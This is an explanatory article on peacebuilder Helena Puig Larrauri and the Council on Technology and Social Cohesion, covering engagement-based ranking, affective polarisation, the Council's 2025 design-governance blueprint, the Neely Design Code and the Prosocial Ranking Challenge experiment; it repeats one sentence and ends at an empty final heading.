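# Helena Puig Larrauri and the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion

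## Who Puig Larrauri and the Council are, and what problem they address

Helena Puig Larrauri is a Spanish peacebuilder who works on the role of digital technology in conflicts and in efforts to settle them. She co-founded the peacebuilding organisation Build Up and leads its strategy. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography *Helena Puig Larrauri*, she also advises the United Nations Mediation Support Unit on digital technologies and is a fellow of Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs.

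Build Up is a founding member of the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, which brings together peacebuilders, researchers and technologists. The Council holds that social media platforms divide people partly because of how companies build them. Most efforts to address this focus on finding and removing harmful posts. The Council wants companies and governments to change the design of the platforms as well.

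### What peacebuilding taught her about social media

Ashoka's *Helena Puig Larrauri* (2018), a profile written for her election as a fellow, traces her interest in conflict to her family. Her grandparents were fascists and her parents were activists against Franco. In 1964 the dictatorship celebrated "25 years of peace", and its opponents answered that they did not want the peace of the graveyards. The slogan still matters to her because a country can be quiet without being peaceful if some of its people have no say in what the peace looks like.

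Puig Larrauri joined the UN Development Programme in Sudan as an intern in 2008. A year later she was managing a peacebuilding programme in the Nuba Mountains, one of the most conflict-prone parts of the country. There she began using digital maps and other data tools with local peacebuilders. She left the UN in 2011 to work as a consultant. In 2014 she founded Build Up with three peers and launched Build Peace, a yearly conference on technology and peacebuilding.

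Much of Build Up's work uses technology to include people who would otherwise be left out of peace processes. On the border between Sudan and South Sudan, its staff taught women to make films about the cross-border agreements, and Ashoka credits the films with changing the priorities of international donors who watched them. In Colombia, by contrast, the government and the FARC guerrillas negotiated in private, and voters then rejected the agreement in a referendum. In a Forbes interview that YouMeWe republished, Puig Larrauri partly blames the secrecy, saying the negotiators had moved too far ahead of the people who would live with the result. When a senior mediator complained to her that every secret negotiation leaked on Twitter, she replied that the time for secret talks was over.

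By then her organisation was also working on conflicts that escalate on social media. In the United States, Build Up used an automated process to find users who were being drawn into partisan hashtags and accounts, and to send them a message inviting them to think about the conversation they were in. If someone answered, a human facilitator took over. When one facilitator asked a man what #MAGA meant to him, he explained and added that this might be the first time in two years that anyone had asked.

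Ashoka reports that in an early round of this work, 10% of more than 1,400 automated prompts received replies, and half of the people who replied went on to a longer conversation. Roughly 140 replies and 70 conversations is a respectable result for unsolicited messages from strangers, but the figures don't measure whether the conversations changed anyone's views. Each conversation also took a trained person's time, which makes the method hard to extend to a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

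The view that runs through her later work comes from this project. In the excerpt published as Ashoka's *Engage With The Signal*, she says that most people "aren't driving polarization, it is happening to them", perhaps without their noticing. People used to encounter these old lines of conflict now and then, at a Thanksgiving dinner for instance, but now encounter them daily on Facebook. The project could not measure how many users drive polarization and how many are drawn into it, because Build Up deliberately left out the instigators and their core followers and wrote only to people who were drifting in. Her claim does fit with what Lisa Schirch, a professor of peacebuilding at the University of Notre Dame, writes for the Council in *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (2025), that relatively few abusive users spread most of the harmful content online.

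### How a feed can set groups against each other

Puig Larrauri and the Council point to engagement-based ranking to explain why divisive posts reach users so often if most users are not driving the process. This kind of ranking orders a feed by how likely the user is to click, comment, share or keep watching.

In an invented town divided by a river, the public water company wants to raise its prices. Three posts could appear at the top of a west-bank resident's feed. The first is a list of the new prices, the second is a complaint that the rise is too steep, and the third is a neighbour's warning that the east-bank families are going to take the west bank's water, as they always have. If the platform expects 3 in every 100 users to react to the price list, 6 to the complaint and 15 to the warning, a feed ranked purely by engagement puts the warning first. Approving shares from the west bank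 and furious replies from the east both raise its score. (Real systems combine many signals, and Puig Larrauri calls engagement the key metric, not the only one.) People who want an audience notice which post spread and write more like it. In a second interview republished by YouMeWe, she describes a vicious circle in which polarising content is engaging, so the algorithm shows it more, which gives people a reason to produce it.

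Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people because of the group they belong to. Residents who disagree about the price of water are having an ordinary political argument, but affective polarisation has set in once west-bank residents dismiss anything an east-bank resident says about water and believe anything their own side says. Puig Larrauri saw this pattern in northeast Iraq, where Build Up and local partners analysed Facebook conversations. Users had come to tie people's opinions to their Arab or Kurdish identity, so they gave more weight to who was speaking than to what was said. She thinks a conflict that reaches this point is likely to turn destructive and escalate to violence.

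In her most recent statement of the problem, *Pau en l'Era Digital* ("Peace in the Digital Age"), Puig Larrauri (2025) puts affective polarisation ahead of the more familiar worry about disinformation, which she considers a signal of the damage or at most a tactic. She argues that a society's shared sense of what is true weakens because people believe others for who they are, until each group has its own truth. She traces the harm to a business model that depends on capturing attention, and expects AI companies that turn to advertising to repeat it.

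The Council's own texts more often speak of "toxic polarization", and Puig Larrauri sometimes treats the two terms as equivalent, but "toxic" describes something more severe. The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's *The Case for Designing Tech for Social Cohesion* (2023), a summary by Schirch, uses the word only for cases where people see other groups as threats to their existence, dehumanise them and justify violence against them. A west-bank resident may dislike the east bank for a lifetime without doing any of this. So an experiment that makes users a little warmer towards their opponents has reduced affective polarisation, but it has not necessarily made violence less likely.

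The Council calls the opposite condition social cohesion, and Schirch divides it into three parts. Individual agency is people's ability to take part in public life, such as having a say on water prices in the river town. Horizontal trust is trust between groups, such as the people on the two banks. Vertical trust is trust between the public and its institutions, such as the water company. The definition is broad, and its parts can change independently. For example, a feed that led both banks to hate the water company would reduce vertical trust but might increase horizontal trust.

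### Why removing posts leaves the problem in place

Moderators would probably leave up the warning about the east bank because it contains no slur or call to violence. Puig Larrauri uses the term "fear speech" for such posts, which seldom break a platform's rules even though people can use them to incite violence. She thinks moderation helps with hate speech but will only ever catch a small part of what divides people.

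The Council's founding claim is that deleting a post leaves the ranking system unchanged, so the next post of the same kind rises in its place. *Toward Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (Schirch, Slachmuijlder and Iyer, 2023) borrows an image from the journalist Maria Ressa, who likened moderation to cleaning a dirty stream one glass of water at a time. In Puig Larrauri's version, the clean water goes straight back into the polluted river, and she concludes that somebody needs to build a filtration plant.

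Schirch and her co-authors also argue that moderation is failing by its own standards. They write that, by some estimates, Facebook removes only 3 to 5% of hate speech in the United States, and that many other countries get far less attention. That figure alone would justify hiring more moderators as much as redesigning the feed. They also argue that some political groups break platform rules more often than others, so even a perfectly consistent moderator will silence one side more, and that side will take it as proof of bias. This problem is harder to solve by hiring.

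Puig Larrauri also draws on peacebuilding to object to taking down hate speech without treating its causes. She sees hate speech as a symptom of a sick society, and thinks removal alone hides the symptom while the speakers move from Facebook to Reddit, or to somewhere more hidden. She compares removal to convicting war criminals, and conversation to restorative justice, which brings them into a dialogue so that a society can heal. She accepts that human rights workers need to get hate speech removed, and that its targets don't owe the speakers a conversation.

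In the Council's founding statement of February 2023, *The Promise of Designing Tech for Social Cohesion*, Harris, Idriss and Schirch call both moderation and regulation necessary but insufficient. They ask for platforms built from the start to strengthen social cohesion, which the Council calls prosocial design. One of its standard examples is Pol.is, an online tool for public consultations that shows participants where they agree. Its comment sections give users no place to write personal attacks on other participants, so nobody has to delete them. Staff at Twitter later drew on Pol.is for Community Notes, the feature that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts.

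This may not fully carry over to a large commercial feed, because people come to a consultation to deliberate, and most people do not open a social media app for that. The Council also found in its own research that some industry staff at a 2022 trust and safety conference said "we tried to optimize for social cohesion, and it didn't work", and that they were sticking with moderation.

Puig Larrauri supports redesigning algorithms but doubts that companies will do so unprompted, because divisive posts hold users' attention, which earns the companies money. She therefore proposed a tax on polarisation in *Societal Divides as a Taxable Negative Externality of Digital Platforms* (Puig, 2023).

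### How the Council arose and who does what

In *Can Tech Promote Social Cohesion?*, an independent report on the Council's first public event, Bernard (2023) traces the idea for the Council to an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. The guest was Shamil Idriss, who heads the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground, and the conversation continued after the recording. According to Schirch (2023), in *A Roadmap for Collaboration on Technology and Social Cohesion*, a working group had formed in 2020 that included those two organisations, the University of Notre Dame, the Alliance for Peacebuilding, More in Common, the Toda Peace Institute and Braver Angels. Build Up is not in that list, but Schirch names it among the founding members in the 2025 blueprint, and its logo appears with theirs on the Council's website.

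The launch conference took place in San Francisco from 23 to 25 February 2023. The co-chairs later put attendance at over 200, half from technology and half from peacebuilding and related work. Bernard, who also counted a couple of hundred people, reports that most of the technology half were researchers or worked for small companies, and that only a few came from firms such as Meta and Google, several of them in a personal capacity. Bernard also regretted the absence of experts in technology law.

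Bernard was not sure that the participants formed a movement. Build Up's contribution, Phoenix, is a tool that helps peacebuilders analyse social media to plan conventional projects, and he could not see how it would help anyone rebuild Facebook. The speakers also differed over the diagnosis. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology seemed to blame the platforms outright, while Schirch said that they amplify existing divisions. Bernard heard little about how much the platforms contribute to division, or about the inconclusive research on that question. Ravi Iyer answered at the conference that nobody needs to settle the share of blame before fixing the problems. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not help a legislator who wants to know how much a redesigned feed would achieve, because redesigning feeds can't reduce polarisation much if they add only a little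 to it.

The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion has grown since then and now reports 77 members and 16 founding steering committee organisations. It works through six hubs. Two deal with prosocial technology, one with policy and the other with design. Another two deal with digital peacebuilding. One is a community of practice for practitioners, and the other works to bring digital peacebuilding into policy. Of the remaining two, one covers deliberative technology (tools such as Pol.is) and the other covers large language models and AI agents.

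In December 2023 the three co-chairs were Schirch, Iyer and Lena Slachmuijlder, a senior adviser at Search for Common Ground. Slachmuijlder still held the post in March 2026, when she spoke at a webinar announced in Build Up's *Intersection of tech governance, peace & security* (2026). Puig Larrauri contributes to the Council, which her organisation helped to found, but was not a co-chair. Schirch alone wrote the 2025 blueprint, the Council's main policy document, and thanks ten contributors, including Puig Larrauri, Iyer and Jonathan Stray.

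Iyer spent more than four years at Meta trying to improve the effect of its algorithms on society. He now manages the University of Southern California's Neely Center, which publishes a design code for social media. Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees) affect society. He argues that only live experiments on the platforms can give dependable results. Puig Larrauri has written with both of them about ranking and polarisation.

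## The Council's blueprint: rules, research and markets for platform design

Schirch published the blueprint for the Council on 5 May 2025. She addresses it to governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and starts from the claim that no platform's design is neutral. Whenever a company builds a feature, it decides what people can do, what it rewards them for, whose posts it amplifies and sometimes what it tricks them into doing.

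She wants these decisions to come under design governance, meaning laws, standards, audits and market incentives aimed at how companies build platforms. She makes nine recommendations in three parts.

| Part | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Design | Certify platforms by tier; require minimum design standards; support middleware |
| Research | Require oversight, transparency and audits; develop a standard for prosocial metrics; protect accredited researchers from legal action |
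| Markets | Enforce competition law; make companies liable for the harm their designs cause; fund prosocial technology |

The parts depend on each other. A regulator can't enforce a design standard without data from the platform, and a company that adopts the standard alone may lose users to a competitor that ignores it.

### One platform through the five tiers

Suppose everyone in the divided river town uses the same free local app, which makes its money from advertising. The water company has announced its higher prices, and the neighbour's warning about the east-bank families is at the top of west-bank feeds.

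Tier 1 sets minimum standards for safety, privacy and users' control over what they see. The app would make children's accounts private by default, let anyone switch off infinite scroll, and stop new accounts from messaging hundreds of strangers. Schirch says this tier leaves the business of advertising and data collection intact.

So does Tier 2, which adds small features to the interface. A resident about to share the warning would first see a question about whether it is accurate, and a reader could press "Respect" instead of "Like". In one experiment that Schirch cites, an accuracy prompt on the share button made participants over 25% less likely to share fake news. The comment-software company OpenWeb warned users whose comments looked offensive. It reported that 34% of them edited the comment, and that 54% of the edits were acceptable. That comes to about 18 improved comments for every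 100 warnings, a decent result for a small feature, although the figures come from the company's own case study.

Tier 3 changes the ranking itself. The app could adopt bridging-based ranking, which favours content approved of by people who usually disagree. The complaint that the price rise is too steep might win approval on both banks, and would then rank above the warning. Experiments would need to test whether this made people on the two banks dislike each other any less. Residents might also spend less time on the app, and Schirch accepts that Tier 3 may reduce the signs of engagement that advertisers rely on.

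Tier 4 covers platforms built for public deliberation. The town would run an online consultation in which residents propose ways to set water prices, see where the two banks agree, and vote. Public and private funders would pay for it instead of advertisers.

In Tier 5 the app would open its posts and user data to middleware, so that a resident could choose a provider such as the local newspaper to filter and order the feed. Schirch wants legislators to require dominant platforms to give certified providers this access. She doesn't explain what would happen to advertising. The app could presumably still sell ad space beside a feed that someone else ranks, but it could no longer tune that feed to keep people scrolling.

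The tier numbering is a little misleading. Schirch calls the scheme a beginning prototype and says that a platform might adopt Tiers 1 and 5 and skip the rest. But in an essay a month later, *Rethinking Digital Platform Design* (Inter Press Service, 2025), she describes the tiers as five levels of increasing ambition. A certifier would have to decide whether the tiers are ranked, because consumers will assume that a Tier 5 badge is better than a Tier 2 badge.

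### The Neely Design Code as a minimum

For the content of Tier 1, Schirch turns to the Neely Design Code, which Iyer's centre drafted with technologists, academics and civil society groups. It has nine points:

1. Let users say what they do and don't want to see, and respect that even when their clicks suggest otherwise.
2. Rank by the quality users perceive instead of by engagement, especially on sensitive topics.
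3. Give priority in public amplification to people whom a varied set of users know and trust.
4. Let users opt out of features that increase usage, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and switch them off by default for minors.
5. Limit how many people a new, untrusted account can reach.
6. Make privacy the default for minors, and wherever many users expect it.
7. Prohibit the public distribution of sexually explicit images of people who have not given permission.
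8. Offer parental controls on the device itself.
9. Publish the results of product experiments that bear on society.

The second point is hard to reconcile with the claim that Tier 1 leaves the advertising model alone. Engagement-based ranking keeps people viewing advertisements, and replacing it is the main aim of Tier 3. If the code is the legal minimum, that minimum is much more demanding than Schirch's description of Tier 1 suggests.

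The fourth point has a different weakness, which is that its protection for adults is an opt-out. *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025), which Iyer helped to write, found that opt-out policies have generally not been effective. Minors get stronger protection because the features are off by default.

Build Up and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt were among the first to sign the code. The Neely Center presents it as a consensus minimum and takes no position on whether companies should adopt it voluntarily or governments should impose it. The centre also says that the code suits large platforms better than small ones. Schirch, by contrast, wants governments to require minimum standards of every company, so that careless platforms can't undercut careful ones.

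Mike Masnick, an outside critic and the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, debated the code at length with Iyer on his podcast. Techdirt (2024) reports that he wasn't entirely convinced. *Nerd Harder*, a critique of American child safety laws, contains two objections that could also apply to the code. The "checklist fallacy" reduces safety to a set of technical features, and the "design determinism myth" overstates design's power over social outcomes. The river town illustrates the second objection, since its families distrusted each other long before they had an app. The ninth point partly answers both objections, because published experiments would show which features work.

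### Building codes, green labels and the certifier

Schirch uses building standards to explain which tiers would be compulsory. Every house must by law meet a building code. LEED, a rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings, is largely voluntary, although some governments reward developers who meet it. Similarly, governments would require every platform to meet Tier 1, while certification for the higher tiers would be voluntary. Schirch suggests companies would seek it for eligibility for public funding, tax relief, and less risk of lawsuits and regulatory penalties.

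An independent non-profit body would audit platforms, check compliance and award the certificates. She proposes it in response to companies that adopt a "prosocial" label for branding, or to head off stricter regulation, while changing nothing. The proposal is reasonable if the body is willing to deny certificates. But she would let either public funds or industry fees pay for it, and a certifier funded by the companies it inspects has a reason to be lenient. She doesn't say who would appoint its board or hear appeals.

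The comparison with construction also depends on inspectors knowing what to look for. Engineers can calculate what load a beam will bear, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a reaction button builds trust. A commenter from a software group called Rorshok wrote under the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's launch announcement, *From Harm to Health*, that the group was trying to build along these lines and asked for a specific list of dos and don'ts. The Neely code comes closest to such a list, but it covers only the first tier.

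### What to measure, and who may look

Companies now judge their products by time spent, clicks and daily users. Schirch also wants measures of social cohesion, calculated mostly from data inside the platform because surveys are slow and expensive. She suggests, for example, measuring individual agency by the share of users who feel part of a community, trust between groups by how often people engage across identity lines, and public trust by using AI to analyze how people talk about government and institutions.

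In their current form, some of these would mislead a regulator. Furious replies from east-bank residents to the warning count as engagement across identity lines, so they raise the app's score unless somebody also judges the tone. The app would also need to know who lives on which bank. Schirch draws on the Peace Data Standard, a Stanford framework for measuring interactions between groups, which includes data on group identity. Collecting that data conflicts with Tier 1, under which platforms are supposed to collect less. In a place like northeast Iraq, a company's record of which users are Arab and which are Kurdish would be dangerous if people who meant them harm obtained it.

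Public trust is the most worrying measure to use as a regulatory target. If regulators reward platforms for a rise in favourable talk about the government, the easiest way to earn the reward is to show people less criticism of it.

If regulators reward platforms for a rise in favourable talk about the government, platforms can most easily earn the reward by showing people less criticism of the government.

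Audits are a stronger idea. Independent auditors would examine algorithms, interfaces and data handling, much as financial auditors examine accounts. In *The case for prosocial tech design governance*, Schirch (2025) adds "algorithmic impact assessments", modelled on environmental assessments, which companies would carry out before launching a new technology. The value of an assessment depends on the standard it uses, however. In The Boston Globe's *The surgeon general has new social media guidelines* (2024), Iyer complains that the European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms assess their risks without specifying how, and argues for independent definitions of safety.

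Platforms' terms of service often forbid the automated collection of posts, and outside researchers who do it anyway risk a lawsuit or even a criminal accusation. Schirch proposes a "safe harbour" that would prevent companies from taking action against accredited researchers who collect publicly visible information in the public interest and protect users' privacy. She notes that existing accreditation systems favour universities in the Global North, but she offers no alternative. This is a serious gap for a peacebuilding council, since many of the people who track online incitement in conflict zones work for small local organisations.

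A safe harbour also wouldn't let researchers test a different design. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (Grüning, Kamin and colleagues, 2025) notes that independent researchers often lack access to live platforms, which makes their experiments less realistic. Companies can experiment on their own platforms whenever they like, but *Making the Case for Actionable Prosocial Design Research* (Hingle and Kamin, 2026) explains that they hesitate because a study showing that a company knew about a harm can become a legal risk. This creates a tension in the blueprint, because stronger liability gives companies a reason to stop studying their own products unless the law also makes them run the studies and publish the results.

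### Changing what pays

Schirch's third part deals with money. Venture capitalists who expect 10 or 100 times their investment back push young companies to grow fast and sell attention, which Schirch thinks makes careful design a handicap. She wants competition authorities to give small platforms fair access to infrastructure and, where necessary, to break up the largest companies. She concedes that a break-up could leave several smaller companies with weaker moderation and inconsistent safety standards.

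On liability, she would make large platforms pay for the harm their designs cause, through insurance, fees or taxes, including a tax of the kind Puig Larrauri proposed. She lists subscriptions, cooperative ownership, grants and government contracts as options for companies that want to do without advertising. Most of these already exist, but none has yet supported a social network on the scale of Facebook, so this part of the blueprint is mainly a list of experiments worth funding.

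### Who decides what counts as prosocial

Schirch raises this objection herself. She warns that a definition of "prosocial" may reflect dominant cultural or political values and marginalise dissenters. She also warns that tools for nudging users or demoting posts can become soft censorship.

The Council's side usually replies that design rules don't touch speech. The Neely Center calls its code "content agnostic", and this is true of most of its nine points. Nobody has to judge a post to switch off autoplay or limit a new account to 20 messages a day. But much of Tier 3 does depend on content. Schirch's examples include filters that demote toxic posts, credibility scores for sources, and systems that rank comments by politeness or logical structure. Somebody has to decide what is toxic or credible, and a ranking that rewards politeness will also push down people who are angry for good reason,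 as Franco's opponents were.

Authoritarian governments make the problem worse. Schirch cites a review by Devika Malik that found some countries developing new technology laws are also extending state control over platforms to suppress dissent. Slachmuijlder, the Council's co-chair, responds in *How to Rethink Regulation with Prosocial Design*, a guide for regulators, with five interventions that she says require neither surveillance nor the policing of speech. Turning off autoplay for children and publishing a log of design changes fit that description. A third intervention, "better feed" modes that promote quality and diversity, leaves governments room to decide what quality means.

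Schirch's safeguards are clear standards, transparent deliberation and pluralistic governance. These might restrain a democratic government, but an authoritarian one will not provide them. A stronger safeguard would be to let states enforce only the content-neutral parts of Tier 1 and leave ranking to voluntary certification. The comparison with building codes supports this approach, but her liability recommendation conflicts with it, because a state that taxes divisive algorithms has to define "divisive" and then puts pressure on ranking.

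In the United States, opponents of design laws have already taken the censorship objection to court. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Google, Meta and TikTok among others, sued over South Carolina's design law the day after it took effect. According to Baird Holm's *NetChoice Continues Challenges Against State Social Media Design Laws* (2026), NetChoice called the law "an unlawful censorship regime". NetChoice has a commercial interest, but judges have taken some of these arguments seriously. Ricci and Lewis (2026), in *States Push Children's Privacy Laws Forward*, observe that courts now demand more precision from laws that regulate product design. A phrase like "sensible rate limits", from the Neely code, would need a number or a test to survive as law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office warns against vague wording for the same reason, but also against being too prescriptive,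 which makes drafting hard even for sympathetic legislators.

Schirch also lists more familiar caveats: agencies that each regulate one piece of the problem, technology that changes faster than law, corporate lobbying, and well-meant features that backfire. She warns of Western bias too, since platforms neglect languages that earn them little. She proposes adapting designs to each context, which is sensible but makes a single international certificate harder to award.

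### How the Council took its ideas to governments

The blueprint grew out of a series of events between December 2023 and April 2025. There were 12 workshops according to its summary and 8 according to its methods page, though both give the number of participants as over 450. The list on the methods page has 12 entries, including a conference, a panel and a round of meetings, which may explain the difference.

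In March 2024, Iyer and Schirch met with Congressional offices and the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. They discussed the Neely Design Code because the blueprint didn't exist yet. According to USC Marshall's *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy*, Iyer also gave the commission an invited talk on how design could counter "dark patterns", interface tricks that mislead consumers.

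The first draft was presented to 24 people in Brussels on 8 October 2024. Another 17 discussed and expanded it in Florence over the next two days, and 28 reviewed a revised version in Waterloo, Ontario, that December. So most of the 450 people contributed ideas or attended related events, while a much smaller group worked through the text.

Reviglio and Giovanardi (2025) turned the Florence workshop's discussion into recommendations in a European University Institute policy brief, *Advancing ‘prosocial tech design’ and shaping the EU's platform design governance*. They also asked how governments could develop and implement the framework. They treat prosocial design as a matter for EU platform policy, whereas Schirch mostly cites EU laws as examples. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) later made a related argument from consumer law. They judge the Digital Services Act insufficient in both scope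 and enforcement to prevent harmful design, and call for a Digital Fairness Act to cover manipulative and addictive features.

After publication, Schirch presented the blueprint to government, industry and academic leaders at a meeting described in the University of Notre Dame's *Designing ethical technology to save democracy*. Slachmuijlder took the draft guide for regulators to a UNESCO conference in Cabo Verde attended by 13 West African governments, and to forums in Lagos and Bangkok. In December 2025 she introduced the finished guide to African media regulators in Dakar, according to the Neely Center's *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*.

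### What anyone has adopted

There is no public sign that a government or company has adopted the five tiers or set up the certification body. The blueprint includes a long list of existing laws with design provisions, such as the EU's data protection regulation and Utah's Digital Choice Act, which Schirch cites as precedents.

The Neely Design Code has a better record, most clearly in Minnesota. A bill introduced there in February 2024 took several elements from it, including private defaults, ranking by users' stated preferences and daily limits for new accounts. Iyer helped design the legislation. By his account in The Boston Globe, a requirement to make it harder for strangers to contact minors was dropped after industry opposition. The law that passed requires platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank posts, the results of their user experiments and their limits on contact with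 strangers. It enacted a version of the code's ninth point a year before the blueprint. However, it lets companies keep the designs they disclose, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office later concluded that broad reporting requirements have often had no material impact.

Minnesota went further in May 2026. KNSI's *Walz signs expanded social media protections for Minnesota kids* (2026) describes a law that bans addictive design features on children's accounts and gives those accounts the strictest privacy settings by default. It passed 132 to 2 in the House and 66 to 0 in the Senate. The law is due to take effect in July 2027, but NetChoice predicts that federal courts will block it first, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for MN children* (2026). The law overlaps with Tier 1, but the Attorney General's report had recommended a similar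 ban three months before the blueprint came out. Design bills introduced in Georgia and Kansas in 2026 follow a different model, written by the privacy group EPIC (2026).

Regulators elsewhere have listened to the Council's members but have not necessarily acted on their advice. The Neely Center (2024) gave formal input on a code of practice under the Digital Services Act, and Iyer presented the Design Code at an event held by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Build Up has discussed the code with the Kenyan and Ghanaian governments. In July 2026, Hingle and Kamin reported the European Commission's preliminary finding that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breaches the Digital Services Act. The finding is an example of design governance in practice, but the Commission was enforcing a law that predates the blueprint.

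Slachmuijlder gives the example of Pinterest, which limited engagement-based features for minors under a separate industry pledge. She also credits Britain's 2021 Age-Appropriate Design Code with 128 design changes by platforms, but says that children in many poorer countries still lack the same protections. The 128 changes are a reason to prefer compulsory standards to voluntary ones.

American courts may now move faster than legislatures. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which Iyer co-wrote, reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, and that a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over a plaintiff's social media addiction. The paper argues that companies this rich can absorb damages and carry on. It calls for courts to order safer default settings, outside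 monitors and legal protection for independent researchers, all of which resemble proposals in the blueprint. However, these cases concern addiction, privacy and child safety, so a court can order remedies for those harms without deciding whether a feed divides people.

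## Whether changing the feed reduces polarisation

The blueprint's third tier is based on the assumption that a platform can make people less hostile to each other by ranking posts differently. Two years earlier, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri had explained in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023) why this might work and which changes to try. Stray then led a large experiment testing several of these changes and published the results in March 2026.

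### The argument for changing the ranking

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want platforms to stop conflict from becoming destructive without suppressing it, because societies sometimes need conflict to put injustices right. Conflict becomes destructive when a quarrel over one issue turns into affective polarisation. Violence comes much later, if at all, so a company that waits for calls to violence before acting has missed most of the process.

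They doubt the popular theory that people become polarised in "filter bubbles", where they see only views like their own. Social media has given most users a wider range of information, and experiments that showed people more from the other side had little effect on polarisation or increased it. They put more weight on the incentives that ranking gives to people who post. Some users inflame conflicts on purpose, for money or power, and can now easily reach thousands of strangers. Others would rather be moderate, but their posts get little attention when they are. In 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive content was spreading furthest, which gave his company a reason to make more of it.

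Facebook's own tests support this account. When the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, visits fell by only 0.18%, but angry reactions fell by more than half, and bullying and inaccurate information declined too. This is good evidence that ranking affects what people see and how they react to it, but it doesn't show that anyone came to dislike their political opponents less.

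Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri anticipate that criticism and answer it with laboratory studies and reports from peacebuilders. In South Sudan, for example, hate speech from Facebook reached fighters without internet access through a network of their peers. An experiment that takes individuals off Facebook would not detect this kind of effect.

They add two points to the Council's case against relying on moderation. Whether a post is dangerous often depends on local history, which a moderator working quickly can't assess. Moderators also make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so if the two sides of a conflict speak different languages, moderation will favour one of them. They accept that stricter moderation may still be necessary when violence is at its peak.

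The paper recommends six changes. Platforms should:

- give less weight to engagement on sensitive topics
- ask users for better feedback than clicks
- make new accounts earn trust before they can reach large numbers of strangers
- promote bridging content
- show people messages designed to reduce hostility
- support peacebuilders who work on the platform

The first had the most evidence in 2023. The fifth had some too, since 23 of the 25 short online exercises tested in one large American trial improved partisans' attitudes towards the other side.

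Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri do not claim that social media is the main cause of conflict, or that it does more harm than good. They concede that theory can't show which design will work best, and that there is no agreed measure for telling constructive from destructive conflict.

### How bridging-based ranking works

To see how bridging-based ranking would change the river town's feed, suppose 100 people on each bank see two posts about the water company.

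| Post | West-bank likes | East-bank likes | Total likes | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's warning about east-bank families | 80 | 2 | 82 | 2 |
| The complaint that the price rise is too steep | 35 | 30 | 65 | 30 |

A feed that counts likes ranks the warning first, by 82 to 65. A simple bridging feed scores each post by its approval in the less enthusiastic group, so the complaint ranks first, by 30 to 2. Under the bridging feed, someone who wants an audience has a reason to write posts that people on the other bank can accept. The score does not measure whether the complaint is fair to the water company.

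Community Notes uses a more elaborate version. It analyses the whole pattern of users' ratings to separate notes that people like for partisan reasons from those they rate highly whatever their side, and publishes only the latter.

### What the 2024 experiment found

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms on American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Three came from a competition that Schirch helped judge, and the organisers chose the other two. Schirch is also a co-author of the paper, and Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the two algorithms that use its software.

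Participants installed a Chrome browser extension on their computers. When they opened one of the sites, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The sample consists of 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Roughly 1,400 people received each algorithm, and about twice as many kept their normal feeds for comparison.

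The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The new feeds started on different dates in September and October, and the last survey took place in January, so participants gave their final answers after about three to four months of changed feeds.

The surveys measured affective polarisation by asking how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table gives the change in an index of these answers, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarisation. An estimate generally needs to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

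| Algorithm | What it did | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | 0.019 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042 | 0.017 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | 0.019 |
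| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' voters should value | −0.011 | 0.018 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044 | 0.017 |
| All five together | | −0.027 | 0.012 |

The combined effect is statistically significant but very small. On average, participants rated their own party's voters about 40 points warmer than the other party's, and the new feeds narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues conclude that the feeds reversed about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which is about 0.6 points a year.

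The result is less certain than that comparison suggests. The 1.5-point change has a standard error of 0.79, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and neither is the change in comfort with friends. Only the two combined are significant, and the researchers' preregistered plan did not say precisely how to combine them. They also registered ten main outcomes, which makes a positive result by chance more likely. When they left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the feeds changed, the estimate fell to 0.015 and was no longer significant.

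However, all five estimates are in the same direction. They share one comparison group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent estimates would be. Piccardi and colleagues provide better support with an earlier ten-day experiment on X, in which they moved posts expressing partisan hostility down the feed and found a change of 2.1 points. Because the two experiments had similar results, a small real effect is more likely than a chance result.

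Participants with the new feeds also came to trust people in general slightly more, by 1.7 points out of 100. Their support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party and knowledge of the news did not change detectably. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that defied stereotypes.

The commercial results were mixed. Average time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes from about three. So a company can't assume that a less divisive feed will reduce the time people spend on its platform.

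### What this means for the third tier

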